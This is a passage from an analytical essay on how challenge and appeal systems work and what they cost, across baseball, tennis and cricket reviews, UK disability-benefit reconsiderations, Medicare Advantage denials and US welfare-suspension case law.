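| 9 | 300 | 36.3% | 291 | 45.7% |

The obvious explanation is that unused challenges are about to expire. Samuel Basallo gave this reason for the challenge that ended Baltimore's game against Texas. It would also explain why success fell further for teams with two challenges left. A team that fails with two left in the ninth inning still has one for the few remaining calls, so it loses almost nothing by failing. The difference between the two groups is about nine percentage points in each of the last two innings, and across both innings it is too large to attribute to chance.

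Late challenges may also fail more often because more is at stake, and a larger G lowers the confidence a player needs to challenge. Baseball Reference groups challenges by how much the situation could affect the result of the game. Players won 46.5% of challenges in the most critical group and between 51% and 57% in the other groups. Teams with two challenges left won only 40% in the eighth and ninth innings combined, so high stakes alone probably can't explain the late fall in success rate.

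The success rate could also have fallen because batters, who win less often than catchers, made more of the late challenges. But batters won 47% of their challenges overall, so the rate would probably have stayed above 40% even if they had made every late challenge. Teams with one challenge left won 49% of their challenges in the last two innings, and higher stakes or more challenges by batters could explain the whole decline for those teams.

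Differences between umpires could also affect the results in the table. A team that still has both challenges in the ninth inning may have had few errors to contest because the umpire was making accurate calls that day. Its late challenges would then fail more often, even if its players were as careful as before.

The timing of the decline also fits the rule only loosely. The value of a saved challenge falls throughout the game, but success rates changed little until the eighth inning. Before then, teams with one challenge left won their challenges about as often as teams with two, although they should have been noticeably more selective. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the number of remaining challenges had a small effect. Players seem to consider expiry mainly near the end of the game.

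The league's article *There's loads of ABS data from last season* reports that in 2025, before the major leagues adopted the system for the regular season, batters were more than twice as likely to challenge in the ninth inning as in the first. Only the fielding side's success rate fell late in games, however. This complicates the explanation further, because batters' success rate should also have fallen if they had merely become willing to take slimmer chances. They may have let even fairly clear errors stand in the early innings, so that many of the additional challenges they made later were good ones.

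## Setting the number of challenges and when they are renewed

Teams challenge more freely in the last innings because their unused challenges are about to expire. The league decides when challenges expire, how many failed challenges to allow and whether a successful one counts against the total. Baseball, tennis and cricket all let players keep a challenge they win, but they differ in how many failures they allow and when they renew challenges.

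### The quotas in three sports

MLB (2025) announced baseball's challenge quota in the September before the system's first season. Most tennis tournaments used a limit of two failed challenges from 2006 to 2008, and an article in the statistics magazine *Significance* describes the rules that followed. *Adjudication in Cricket* (Borooah, 2023) gives cricket's limits before and during the Covid pandemic.

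| | Failed challenges allowed | When players get more |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, 2006–2008 | Two per set at most tournaments | Each set |
| Tennis, later rule | Three per set, usually with one more in a tie-break | Each set, and every 12 games once a set without a tie-break reaches 6–6 |
| Test cricket | Two per innings, raised to three during the pandemic | Each innings, and from September 2013 to September 2017 also after 80 overs |
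| One-day international cricket | One per innings, raised to two during the pandemic | Each innings |
| Major League Baseball, from 2026 | Two per game | One in each extra inning that a team starts with none |

A tie-break is a deciding game played when a set reaches six games all. Test matches, cricket's longest form, last up to five days. An over is six balls.

Baseball teams play extra innings when the score is level after nine. ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026) reports that the additional challenges for extra innings do not accumulate, so a team gets one in the tenth inning only if it has none left. A team therefore gains nothing by saving its last challenge for extra innings, although a team that still has two can keep both.

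### Why success should not use up a challenge

The rule for challenging, q > L / (G + L), assumes that a player loses L, the value of an unused challenge, only when a challenge fails. If successful challenges were also used up, he would lose L whatever the result, so he should challenge only when qG > L, or q > L / G.

If G is 0.2 runs and L is 0.1, the required confidence rises from 33% to 50%. If L is larger than G, even a player who is certain that a call was wrong should let it stand. Nathaniel Lowe's successful first-pitch challenge gained 0.032 runs and put 0.085 at risk. If winning had also used up the challenge, he would have been wrong to make it even if he had seen the pitch perfectly. The 0.085 would change under a different rule, but players would still have to accept small errors they were sure about.

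Letting players keep successful challenges also gives more attempts to those who choose well. If a fraction s of a team's challenges succeed, it makes 1 / (1 − s) challenges for each failure on average. At baseball's 54% success rate, a team could make about 4.3 challenges by its second failure. At the 28% that Borooah reports for Test cricket after September 2017, the figure is about 2.8. Two sports with the same quota can therefore allow quite different numbers of appeals.

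### Cricket's experiment with renewal

In *The art of the review*, the statistician Davis (2017) compiled more than 2,100 Test reviews, from the introduction of the Decision Review System in November 2009 to March 2017. Of the decisions reviewed, 26.2% were overturned. In innings lasting more than 100 overs, the rate of reviews was fairly steady for the first 60 overs, then rose by about a third between overs 70 and 80. Between overs 80 and 90, it was nearly double the rate before the 70th over.

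Teams had good reason to behave this way while the allowance was renewed after 80 overs. Just before the renewal, their remaining reviews were about to expire, like baseball's challenges in the ninth inning, and after it they had a full allowance again. The fielding side can also take a new, harder ball after 80 overs, which tends to trouble batters more, so renewal may not explain all of the later increase. It better explains the rise in the ten overs before, when the ball was old.

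Combining Davis's yearly figures shows what happened to the number of corrections:

| Period | Matches | Reviews per match | Overturn rate | Corrections per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 to August 2013, no renewal during an innings | 93 | 9.0 | 27% | 2.4 |
| September 2013 to August 2016, renewal after 80 overs | 90 | 9.7 | 23% | 2.2 |
| September 2016 to March 2017, renewal and a new standard for reversals | 32 | 12.6 | 32% | 4.0 |

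Teams requested more reviews after the 2013 change but did not get more decisions corrected. The simplest explanation is that they used the extra reviews on decisions that were unlikely to be overturned. Umpires may also have improved, leaving fewer errors to find. And many innings end before 80 overs, so the change could not have had a large effect on the average match.

Corrections rose sharply in the last period, although the number of reviews allowed had not changed. In September 2016, cricket made it easier for a review to turn "not out" into "out" in leg-before-wicket (lbw) decisions, which concern balls blocked by the batter's leg. Davis thinks this increased both reviews and reversals. India agreed to use the system a month later, so the matches were not quite comparable. Still, the standard for reversing a decision probably mattered more than renewing the reviews.

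In September 2017, cricket stopped renewing teams' reviews after 80 overs. Borooah says teams had been making frivolous requests as the 80th over approached. In the few years after the change, teams made 1,141 Test reviews and won 325. This 28% success rate was higher than the rate in the first three years of renewal, although the easier standard for lbw reversals may account for some of the difference.

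### What cricket's review rates can show

In cricket, as in baseball, people do best when they contest something they could observe. Batters won 34% of their reviews in Davis's data and fielding sides about 20%. A batter usually knows whether he touched the ball, and reviewers overturned 40% of the reviewed decisions on catches by the wicketkeeper, who stands behind the stumps. They overturned only 22% of reviewed lbw decisions, where both sides have to guess the path of a ball that never reached the stumps. Lbw decisions still made up about 74% of all reviews.

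Chicago Booth Review (2015) reports on an earlier study covering part of the same period, in which the economist Ram Shivakumar examined 1,201 challenges in 126 matches between 2009 and 2014. About 26% of the challenges succeeded. The International Cricket Council, the sport's governing body, put umpires' overall error rate at 8%, so the decisions players contested were about three times as likely to be wrong as decisions in general.

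Shivakumar also found that reviewers were more likely to reverse an lbw decision of "out" than one of "not out", and concluded that umpires' errors were biased against batters. That does not necessarily follow, because fielding sides may have challenged on weaker grounds than batters did. Reviewers would then reverse a smaller share of the challenged "not out" decisions even if umpires made both kinds of error equally often.

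Borooah compared the accuracy of decisions before and after review, but only for one match, the first Test between England and Australia in 2013. According to the University of Ulster, reviews raised the share of correct decisions from 93.1% to 95.8%. They therefore corrected 39% of the errors (2.7 of 6.9 percentage points). This is about twice baseball's correction rate by number, but one match is too little evidence to conclude that cricket's system works better.

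The equipment cost about $60,000 a day, or $300,000 for a five-day Test. Before September 2013, teams won 2.4 corrections per match, so each correction cost about $125,000. Borooah suggested that training umpires and finding better ones might achieve the same improvement for less. Most of the equipment cost does not depend on how many reviews the teams request, so a quota saves time but little money.

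### The case for a quota

The time that challenges take matters more in some sports than in others. At 13.8 seconds each, challenges to all of the roughly 160 called pitches in a baseball game would add about 37 minutes. Players with unlimited challenges would not challenge every call, but they would have no reason to accept any that hurt them. Under the quota, they challenged one call in 39 during the first three weeks of the 2026 season, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. In cricket, a reviewer may have to study several replays. Davis finds many reviews tedious and suggests limiting each one to 90 seconds. He expects umpires would refer almost every lbw appeal if they could start reviews themselves, as they already do with run-outs, another way a batter can be out.

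A quota also gives players a reason to save their challenges for calls that matter. In MLB's 2025 trial, players challenged 6.9% of the calls on full counts and 1.9% of those on the first pitch. This doesn't show that the quota caused the difference, since players might challenge important calls more often even if challenges were unlimited.

Some people in the sport value the skill that a quota demands. Aaron Boone, who manages the New York Yankees, called it "a new muscle for players to learn". Challenges seem to have a modest effect on results. The Associated Press reports that Cincinnati gained the most from them in 2026, a net 16.8 runs, while Cleveland lost the most, a net 13.4. Over a 162-game season, the difference is less than a fifth of a run per game, and Cleveland still reached the playoffs.

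In cricket, Borooah calls the use of reviews a fourth skill, alongside batting, bowling and fielding, and says that using them badly can lose a team the match. Some teams have had less chance than others to learn this skill. Women's teams had used the review system at World Cups, but did not have it in an ordinary series between two countries until September 2020. Even England's relatively well-funded women's team had no facilities for practising reviews. If a quota rewards practice, it partly favours those with the resources to practise.

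### Known errors and free challenges

Once a team has used up its quota, a plainly wrong call can stand. The article in Significance objects to this in tennis, where a player could lose a major final because of an error that everyone watching had seen. It also argues that managing challenges has nothing to do with finding the better tennis player, and that a quota disadvantages a player who happens to face many close calls. The last objection would be stronger if successful challenges counted against the limit. Only failed challenges do, though a player who faces many very close calls has more chances to make them.

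The article proposes letting players challenge without risk on the most important points. It defines a point's importance as the difference between a player's chance of winning the match if he wins the point and his chance if he loses it. Suppose the fifth set of a match stands at five games all and 30–30, and the server wins 62% of the points on his serve while his opponent wins 60% on his own. The server has a 60.3% chance of winning the match if he wins the next point and a 37.3% chance if he loses it, so a wrong call would lower one player's chance by 23 percentage points.

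The method calculates a point's importance by multiplying the importance of the point to the game, of the game to the set, and of the set to the match. The article's suggested threshold is about 10.4 percentage points. At two sets all and three games all, the set has an importance of 1 and the game 0.420, so a point qualifies if its importance to the game is at least 0.247 (0.247 × 0.420 × 1 = 0.104). The game's opening point just qualifies, a point at 30–40 qualifies easily with an importance of 0.727, and a point at 40–0 does not qualify. In a fifth-set tie-break, most points would qualify.

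On those points L would be zero, and a player should challenge any call that might be wrong. An earlier bad guess could no longer leave the most serious errors uncorrected, a problem that arose about once in 320 sets in Tennis Abstract's simulation. But the tensest parts of a match would have more interruptions, and players might challenge just to get a rest. The proposal is best seen as protection against a rare but very serious error. An agency could apply the same idea by exempting its most serious decisions from its limit on appeals.

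### Letting the machine call every pitch

Concern about delay is a reason to prefer limited challenges to unlimited ones, but not to full automation. When MLB tested a fully automated strike zone in the minor leagues, the system sent each call to the umpire through an earpiece, so nobody had to stop the game to correct him. South Korea's top baseball league adopted automated calls for every pitch in 2024. In principle, automating every call removes the errors that American players leave uncontested, which are about four-fifths of the total.

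MLB tried full automation from 2019, tested it alongside challenges from 2022 and used only challenges from 2024. In a 2024 survey, only 8% of players and coaches favoured full automation. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation. Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, called the players' strong preference for challenges "a key factor" in the decision. Umpires' views are less clear, but several league executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would rather have full automation than challenges.

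More than nine in ten players and coaches therefore preferred a system that would leave some wrong calls uncorrected. They had reasons beyond accuracy, such as preserving catchers' skill with borderline pitches. A person refused a benefit has no comparable interest in preserving the official's mistakes, so the survey is poor evidence of how the public would want an agency to handle errors.

### When tennis removed the challenge

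Leading tennis tournaments have instead dropped challenges and adopted electronic line calling. The Australian Open tells players that they no longer get challenges and that the system's calls are "immediate and final". Wimbledon allowed challenges from 2007 to 2024, according to Dayton Daily News' *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed*, and replaced its line judges with the electronic system in 2025.

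On July 6 that year, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova needed one more point to win the game. Kartal hit a backhand that landed well beyond the baseline, but the system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted the match and telephoned the staff who ran the system.

Replays showed that the ball was out. But according to TNT Sports (2025), Helwerth announced that the system had been "unable to track the last point" and ordered the players to play it again. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game. She told the umpire that he had taken the game away from her, though she won the match 7–6, 6–4.

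The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, first said an operator had switched the system off for that point. It later found that the system had been off on part of one side of the court for a whole game. According to the club's statement in Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, the system missed three calls in that time. The umpire, Helwerth, made two of them himself without knowing the system was off. The fault became apparent only on the third, when a ball landed so far out that both he and the player stopped.

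According to the Associated Press (2025), Wimbledon had also scrapped its procedure for reviewing calls by replay, so Helwerth had no better remedy than having the point played again. This did not give the point or the game back to the player who had won them. A challenge to the tracking system might not have helped while part of it was switched off, but under the earlier arrangement a line judge would also have been watching the baseline. The tournament had removed line judges' calls and the appeal at the same time, which left no backup when the tracking system failed.

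One lost game is too little evidence that line judges were more accurate. The system covered 18 courts with more than 450 cameras, and the line judges it replaced had made errors often enough for players to want challenges. But RNZ (2025) reports another error at the same tournament within days. Allowing appeals only for such errors would probably take little time, because players would have few obvious mistakes to contest.

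The All England Club said it had changed the system after the failure, and in 2026 it introduced video reviews on six courts. Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) reports that players can use these reviews to contest an umpire's judgement, such as whether a ball bounced twice or touched a player's racket. Players can request any number of reviews, unlike the old line-call challenges, according to SPORTbible. They still cannot challenge the electronic line calls.

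## Setting the cost of an appeal in public benefits

Sports leagues chose their quotas deliberately, but a benefits agency may determine how hard it is to appeal without meaning to, through the design of a form or the length of a telephone queue. Economists have argued that this difficulty can be useful because it may discourage people who were rightly refused, while people with good cases will still be willing to appeal.

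### Shavell's case for a cost

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system should hear appeals at all when it could spend the money on making first decisions more accurate. He argued that the people involved often know when a decision is wrong. If most appeals come from people with that knowledge, the state re-examines only a small group of cases, many of them wrongly decided, whereas improving first decisions means spending more on every case. This also explains why the disappointed party starts the appeal, since a tribunal that picked cases for itself would not have the same knowledge.

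The argument works only if people with bad cases stay away. Both groups want the benefit, but a wrongly refused person has a better chance of winning and so expects to gain more by appealing. Let G be the amount at stake, p the wrongly refused person's chance of success and r the rightly refused person's chance. If an appeal costs c whether it succeeds or fails, only the wrongly refused person appeals when:

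pG > c > rG

In his *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), Shavell points out that the state can correct a cost outside this range. It can charge a fee to raise the cost above rG when it is so low that everyone appeals, or pay a subsidy to bring it below pG when it is so high that nobody does.

Suppose wrongly refused people win 80% of their appeals and rightly refused people win 10%, and that, because appealing takes effort, each appeals only if the expected gain exceeds 150. With 600 at stake, a wrongly refused person expects to gain 480 and a rightly refused person 60, so only the wrongly refused person appeals. With 150 at stake, the expected gains are 120 and 15, so neither appeals. The effort of appealing therefore deters only rightly refused people when the claim is large, but it deters everyone when the claim is small, and wrongful refusals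 of small claims go uncorrected.

### Charging only those who lose

The result changes if the appellant loses the 150 only when her appeal fails, just as a baseball player loses a challenge only when the call stands. The table shows each person's average gain or loss from appealing.

| Amount at stake | Person | Everyone pays 150 | Only losers pay 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Wrongly refused | 480 − 150 = 330 | 480 − 0.2 × 150 = 450 |
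| 600 | Rightly refused | 60 − 150 = −90 | 60 − 0.9 × 150 = −75 |
| 150 | Wrongly refused | 120 − 150 = −30 | 120 − 0.2 × 150 = 90 |
| 150 | Rightly refused | 15 − 150 = −135 | 15 − 0.9 × 150 = −120 |

A failure-only cost of 150 separates the two people at both stakes. On average, it takes 30 from the wrongly refused person and 135 from the rightly refused one. Schwartz, in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that the state cannot charge more for unfounded appeals because it cannot tell who is bringing them. A failure-only cost partly avoids this problem because the state imposes it after the result is known, provided that reviewers are usually right.

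With these success rates, an unconditional cost of 150 deters unfounded appeals but not well-founded ones when the stake is between 187.50 and 1,500. If the 150 is charged only when an appeal fails, the range is 37.50 to 1,350. The failure-only cost therefore keeps well-founded appeals worthwhile for much smaller claims, but it is slightly worse at discouraging unfounded appeals over large ones, because above 1,350 even someone with a 10% chance of success finds an appeal worth trying.

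When every appellant bears a cost, an agency can compensate those who win so that only those who lose bear it. A fee is easy to refund, but it is much harder to put a price on an afternoon spent on hold or months of worry.

### Where the sorting breaks down

An appeal might have to carry a high cost to deter people who were rightly refused Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main benefit for disabled adults in England and Wales. *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) gives the standard 2026/27 payment for help with daily living as £76.70 a week, or about £3,988 a year. A rightly refused person with a 10% chance of winning would expect to gain about £399 from the first year's payments alone. A £150 cost imposed on every appeal would not deter them, and a cost imposed only on failed appeals would have to exceed £443.

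Many people who need the benefit could not pay that much to appeal. Shavell's condition compares the cost of an appeal with its expected gain and assumes that the person can pay. Someone who has £100 cannot pay £150, however good her case. A deposit that the agency returns to winners does not help her either, because she has to raise it first.

A person who can just afford to lose an appeal may still be unwilling to take the risk. Economists often assume that doubling a person's money does her the same amount of good whether she starts with 100 or 10,000. Under that assumption, a person wrongly refused 150 would appeal if she had 1,600 in savings and a failed appeal cost 150. With savings of 160 she would not, because she would have a one-in-five chance of being left with 10. The appeal is worth 90 on average in both cases, so the cost deters the poorer person even though her case is just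 as strong.

People also have to guess their chances, and charging only those who lose, rather than everyone who appeals, does little to prevent the mistakes that result from bad guesses. With 600 at stake, a person should appeal if she puts her chance of success above 25% when everyone pays, or above 20% when only losers pay. A wrongly refused person who believes her chance is 15% won't appeal under either arrangement, and a rightly refused person who believes his is 50% will appeal under both.

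Reviewers' errors also weaken the sorting. If wrongly refused people won only 50% of their appeals and rightly refused people won 30%, their expected gains from a claim worth 600 would be 300 and 180. Both groups would therefore appeal at a cost of 150, even if winners had to pay it too. An unconditional cost between 180 and 300 would still separate them, but this range shrinks as reviewers get worse and disappears if they cannot tell good cases from bad. With a failure-only cost, even at the original 80% success rate, one in five wrongly refused people who appealed would lose both the benefit and the 150 because of a reviewer's mistake.

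Schwartz's more fundamental criticism was that perfect sorting would undermine itself. If only wrongly refused people appealed, a sensible reviewer could grant every appeal without reading the file, and everyone would then have a reason to appeal. Shavell answered that procedural rules should forbid reviewers from treating the appeal itself as evidence. He asked several teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that a judge who gave this as a reason would be acting improperly. Schwartz thought a rational judge would draw the inference anyway. The dispute probably matters little for benefits, where costs sort people too badly for an appeal to be strong evidence of a wrongful refusal.

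### What an appeal costs a disabled claimant

A health professional assesses each PIP claimant and recommends a score, and a DWP case manager then makes the decision. The figures on PIP appeals are therefore evidence about contesting human decisions. A claimant who disagrees must ask DWP to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, before she can appeal to an independent tribunal. Both stages are free, according to Maxwell in *PIP Appeal Guide for Arthritis*, so the only burdens are time, effort and stress.

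Researchers use the term "administrative burdens" for the demands an appeal makes on people. They usually distinguish between learning about a right, complying with the procedure and bearing the psychological strain. DWP's research found all three in interviews with 37 claimants, 17 of whom had asked for a reconsideration.

The decision letter explains how to dispute a decision, but some people who did not challenge theirs could not remember reading this. Others understood the process only after rereading the letter several times or getting help. Some had assumed that DWP would contact their doctors, and discovered only after a refusal that they needed to send medical evidence themselves. One was still waiting to see a specialist and had little to send.

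Claimants could ask for a reconsideration by phone or by post. One spent about an hour and 45 minutes on hold. Another had no printer and went into work while ill to print the form. Several found printing and posting documents physically demanding, and people with anxiety found the phone calls stressful. One person who had not challenged the decision said, "If you challenge something, it's a fight," and had expected a challenge to be harder than applying.

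These burdens fall most heavily on some of the people the benefit is meant to help. In Shavell's simple condition, everyone faces the same cost, but appealing is harder for someone who struggles to leave home or speak on the telephone. Suppose the burden of an appeal is equivalent to 500 for a severely ill person and 50 for a healthier one. With 600 at stake and the original success rates, the ill person does not appeal even if DWP wrongly refused her, because her expected gain is only 480. The healthier person appeals even if DWP rightly refused him, because his expected gain of 60 exceeds his burden of 50.

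The interviews partly support Shavell's assumption about motives. People who had felt sure they were eligible were more likely to challenge a refusal, and those who had thought themselves ineligible generally did not. But people who felt sure could be wrong. A few angry claimants also used the reconsideration to complain about how DWP had treated them, with little hope of changing the award. Others gave up because they were exhausted or believed DWP would not change its decision. With only 37 interviews and no record of how the challenges turned out, the research cannot show how common each motive was or how many good cases people abandoned.

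Fear of reprisal could also deter claimants. DWP examines the whole case again, so someone with a partial award might worry about losing it. Claimants also depend on the same department for future payments. The research summary does not list this fear among the barriers, but that is weak evidence that it is rare, since a frightened claimant might not admit it to an interviewer working for DWP.

### People who stop after the first refusal

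DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows the 3.6 million initial decisions that case managers made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked for 710,000 reconsiderations, equal to 20% of those decisions. DWP changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed, and 34% led to an appeal. At least half, or about 350,000, therefore ended with neither a new award nor an appeal, though a few of the more recent claimants may still appeal.

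Claimants who went on to appeal did much better. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions that reached a hearing. In another 19% of appeals, DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, having already decided the case twice. New evidence may explain some of the changes, but claimants who stopped after the reconsideration never had their cases reviewed again.

When the dispute concerned a review of an existing award, DWP changed even more of the decisions under appeal before a hearing (45%), and tribunals overturned 80% of those they heard. Either the earlier reconsiderations had missed many errors, or claimants had found much better evidence by the time they appealed.

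A first refusal may also mislead claimants about their chances. Someone who knows that only 16% of reconsiderations succeed could reasonably expect similar odds at a tribunal. If a wrongly refused person has 600 at stake and now puts her chance at 20%, she expects to gain only 120. That is less than the further 150 she would have to spend, so she gives up, even though her real chance might still be 80%.

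The 65% does not show how many of the people who stopped would have won. The same figure could result from a reconsideration that persuades people with bad cases to stop, which saves everyone time, or from one that exhausts people with good cases, which leaves errors in place.

Politicians can also choose a much smaller figure. In November 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn. The government answered, in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), that tribunals had overturned 3% of initial decisions from April 2021 to March 2026. This is correct, but it counts every decision, even those that gave claimants all they wanted. It also leaves out decisions that DWP changed itself, either on reconsideration or by conceding an appeal. Adding these brings the total to about 7%, though none of these figures measures how many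 decisions were wrong.

There is a reasonable case for making people go back to the department first. DWP changed roughly 110,000 awards this way without the expense of a hearing. But even a claimant with overwhelming evidence has to take this step, and in April 2026 the median reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, analysed a system in which an appeals court can first decide whether a case deserves a full hearing. He concluded that this preliminary step suits appellants with moderate chances, while those with strong cases should go straight to an appeal, and that appellants should be able to choose. The argument for letting a PIP claimant skip the first step is stronger, because she has to return to the department that refused her, whereas Shavell's preliminary step takes place at the appeals court.

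### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for people covered by Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. The plans require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to cover them. If the insurer refuses, the patient can appeal, or the doctor can appeal on the patient's behalf.

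According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. That makes roughly 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials.

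The published figures don't show what share of wrong denials appeals corrected, because they don't show how many of the 3.6 million uncontested denials were wrong. If four-fifths were wrong, the same share that was reversed on appeal, then appeals corrected only about 11.5% of the errors. But patients and doctors may have contested the most obviously mistaken denials. If only 10% of the uncontested ones were wrong, appeals corrected about 51%. Both calculations treat every reversal as the correction of an error and assume that insurers upheld no wrong denials on appeal.

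A reversal may not mean that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The patient still had to wait for treatment, but to prevent such delays an insurer would need to improve its request form more than its medical judgement.

People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. This gives some reason to think that many good cases still go uncontested. If nearly everyone with a good case had already been appealing in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen sharply. The inference is uncertain because insurers may also have changed which requests they denied.

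Appeal rates and success rates show no consistent relationship across types of care or insurers. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, people appealed against 19.6% of ambulance denials in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed against only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of the appeals. Shavell's argument would predict this difference if appealing over equipment cost more relative to its value, so that only people with strong cases appealed. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, however, Kaiser Permanente had the smallest share of denials appealed, 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, 51%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle disagreements before they become formal appeals.

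More recent figures are harder to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed in 2025. This can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 80.7%, because the newer analysis covers only the largest insurers and excludes urgent requests. Insurers also had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number they received, so an insurer that reported 0% might have rejected every appeal or received none.

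The figures for both years also combine decisions by people with decisions by software. Insurers use artificial intelligence in prior authorisation, but these statistics do not show whether patients appeal its denials more often than denials by people, or win more of those appeals. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with such technology.

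### Which costs to remove

Some of the work in an appeal helps the reviewer. A letter from a specialist takes effort to obtain, but it may show that the first decision was wrong. Time spent on hold or looking for a printer gives the reviewer no information. Removing these obstacles might bring in more weak appeals, but it would also stop penalising people for being poor or ill.

The claimants in DWP's study suggested putting the reconsideration form in the same envelope as the decision and letting people submit it online. They also wanted to keep the telephone option, since some disabilities make typing harder than talking. An agency can also reduce the need for appeals by helping people supply the right evidence when they first apply. DWP's *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) reports that an official review called in November for PIP to be replaced. In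 the meantime, the review recommends a simpler application form, clearer guidance on evidence and advocates to support claimants.

Agencies can also spare people the effort of the second stage. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. There is no such rule for Medicaid managed care, which mostly covers people on low incomes, or for the plans sold to individuals through the federal marketplace. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace plans in 2025, compared with the 67% in Medicare Advantage. KFF cites a suggestion by the US health department's inspector general that insurers look more carefully at their denials when they know an outsider will check them. The patients and treatments differ too, so the rule may account for only part of the gap.

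Automatic referral would require far more reviewers in a system like PIP's. Claimants lodged about 250,000 appeals against the initial decisions of 2021 to 2025, and about 350,000 other cases ended after an unsuccessful reconsideration. Sending those 350,000 cases to the tribunal as well would have more than doubled its workload, unless DWP had responded by correcting more of its errors first.

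## Setting deadlines and deciding what happens during an appeal

The harm a wrong decision does before an appeal corrects it depends on when the person learns of the decision, how long she has to object, whether the decision takes effect in the meantime and how long the review takes. These factors interact. A long wait for a tribunal does less harm to a claimant who keeps her benefit during it, and a generous deadline is useless to someone who doesn't know it has started.

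### Fast appeals in sport

A baseball player hears the umpire's call at once, has about two seconds to challenge it and usually gets the answer before the next pitch. According to *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, umpires refuse a challenge that comes late or that they think a teammate or the dugout prompted, but the team keeps the challenge. The league also delays pitch-location data and the broadcast picture of the strike zone by a few seconds and bars teams from using their own ball-tracking systems. NBC Sports' *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained* says clubs could otherwise use technology to tell players when to challenge.

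These rules save time but exclude the best evidence. If players could wait for the broadcast picture, they would rarely lose a challenge and would leave few serious errors uncorrected. A benefits agency has no similar reason to keep evidence from claimants, because it is not testing their judgement. A short deadline for benefits appeals shuts out people who are still waiting for a doctor's letter.

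Even a very fast appeal can come too late to fully correct an error. When a tennis official wrongly calls a ball out, the rally stops. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, explain that the rally cannot resume after a successful challenge, so the umpire must either award the point to the challenger or order a replay. Suppose a player had a 90% chance of winning the rally when the call stopped it, and has a 60% chance in a replay. The replay restores only two-thirds of the chance she lost. If her chance had been 30% when the rally stopped, the replay would leave her better off than a correct call would have.

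Players could avoid this problem by finishing the rally and checking the call afterwards, although some of the rallies they finished would not count. The legal equivalent is suspensive effect, the rule that nobody carries out a decision while an appeal against it is pending.

### Whether a benefit should stop during an appeal

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a recipient's welfare payments after seven days' notice. The recipient could send a written statement to a senior official, but if that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped immediately. She could have a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. If she won, the city paid her everything it had wrongly withheld.

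In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments. Twenty recipients had sued, including Juan DeJesus, who lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. The Court found that back pay was not enough, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while she waited, and having to search for food and shelter would make it harder for her to fight the decision. The state's rules promised a hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but the opinion records a concession that officials did not keep to those limits.

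Six years later, the court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability benefits before a hearing. The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* set out three factors for deciding how much protection a person should have before the government takes something from her:

1. how much the loss would matter to her
2. how likely the existing procedure is to take it wrongly, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
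3. the government's interest, including what the safeguards would cost

The court thought people on disability benefits were less likely to be destitute than people on welfare, because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty. It also thought a hearing would add less when the main evidence was medical reports. Both points are about typical cases, and a disabled person with no savings may need her payments as badly as anyone on welfare.

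Suppose an agency stops paying a benefit of 100 a week to 100 people. All of them appeal, the appeals take ten weeks, and 40 people win. If the agency keeps paying everyone during the appeals, it overpays each of the 60 who lose by 1,000. If it later recovers half of the total, it loses 30,000. If it stops paying instead, the 40 winners eventually get their arrears but spend ten weeks without the money. Continuing the payments is better if the wait would do each of the 40 more than 750 worth of harm, for example through eviction or expensive borrowing. That is likely for people who live on the benefit and less likely for people with savings.

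Continued payments also give people with bad cases a reason to appeal. This weakens the sorting Shavell wanted, in which the cost of appealing deters people with bad cases but not those with good ones. The agency can make losers repay the money, but this may discourage people who have good cases but are unsure of winning. A faster review avoids that trade-off because it reduces both the harm of waiting and the reward for delay.

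American disability rules now let people whose benefits stop because officials think their health has improved choose to keep receiving payments during the first stages of an appeal, though they may have to repay them if they lose. They have 60 days to appeal but usually only ten to ask for the payments to continue. Someone who takes three weeks to find an adviser can still appeal, but she may have lost her income by then.

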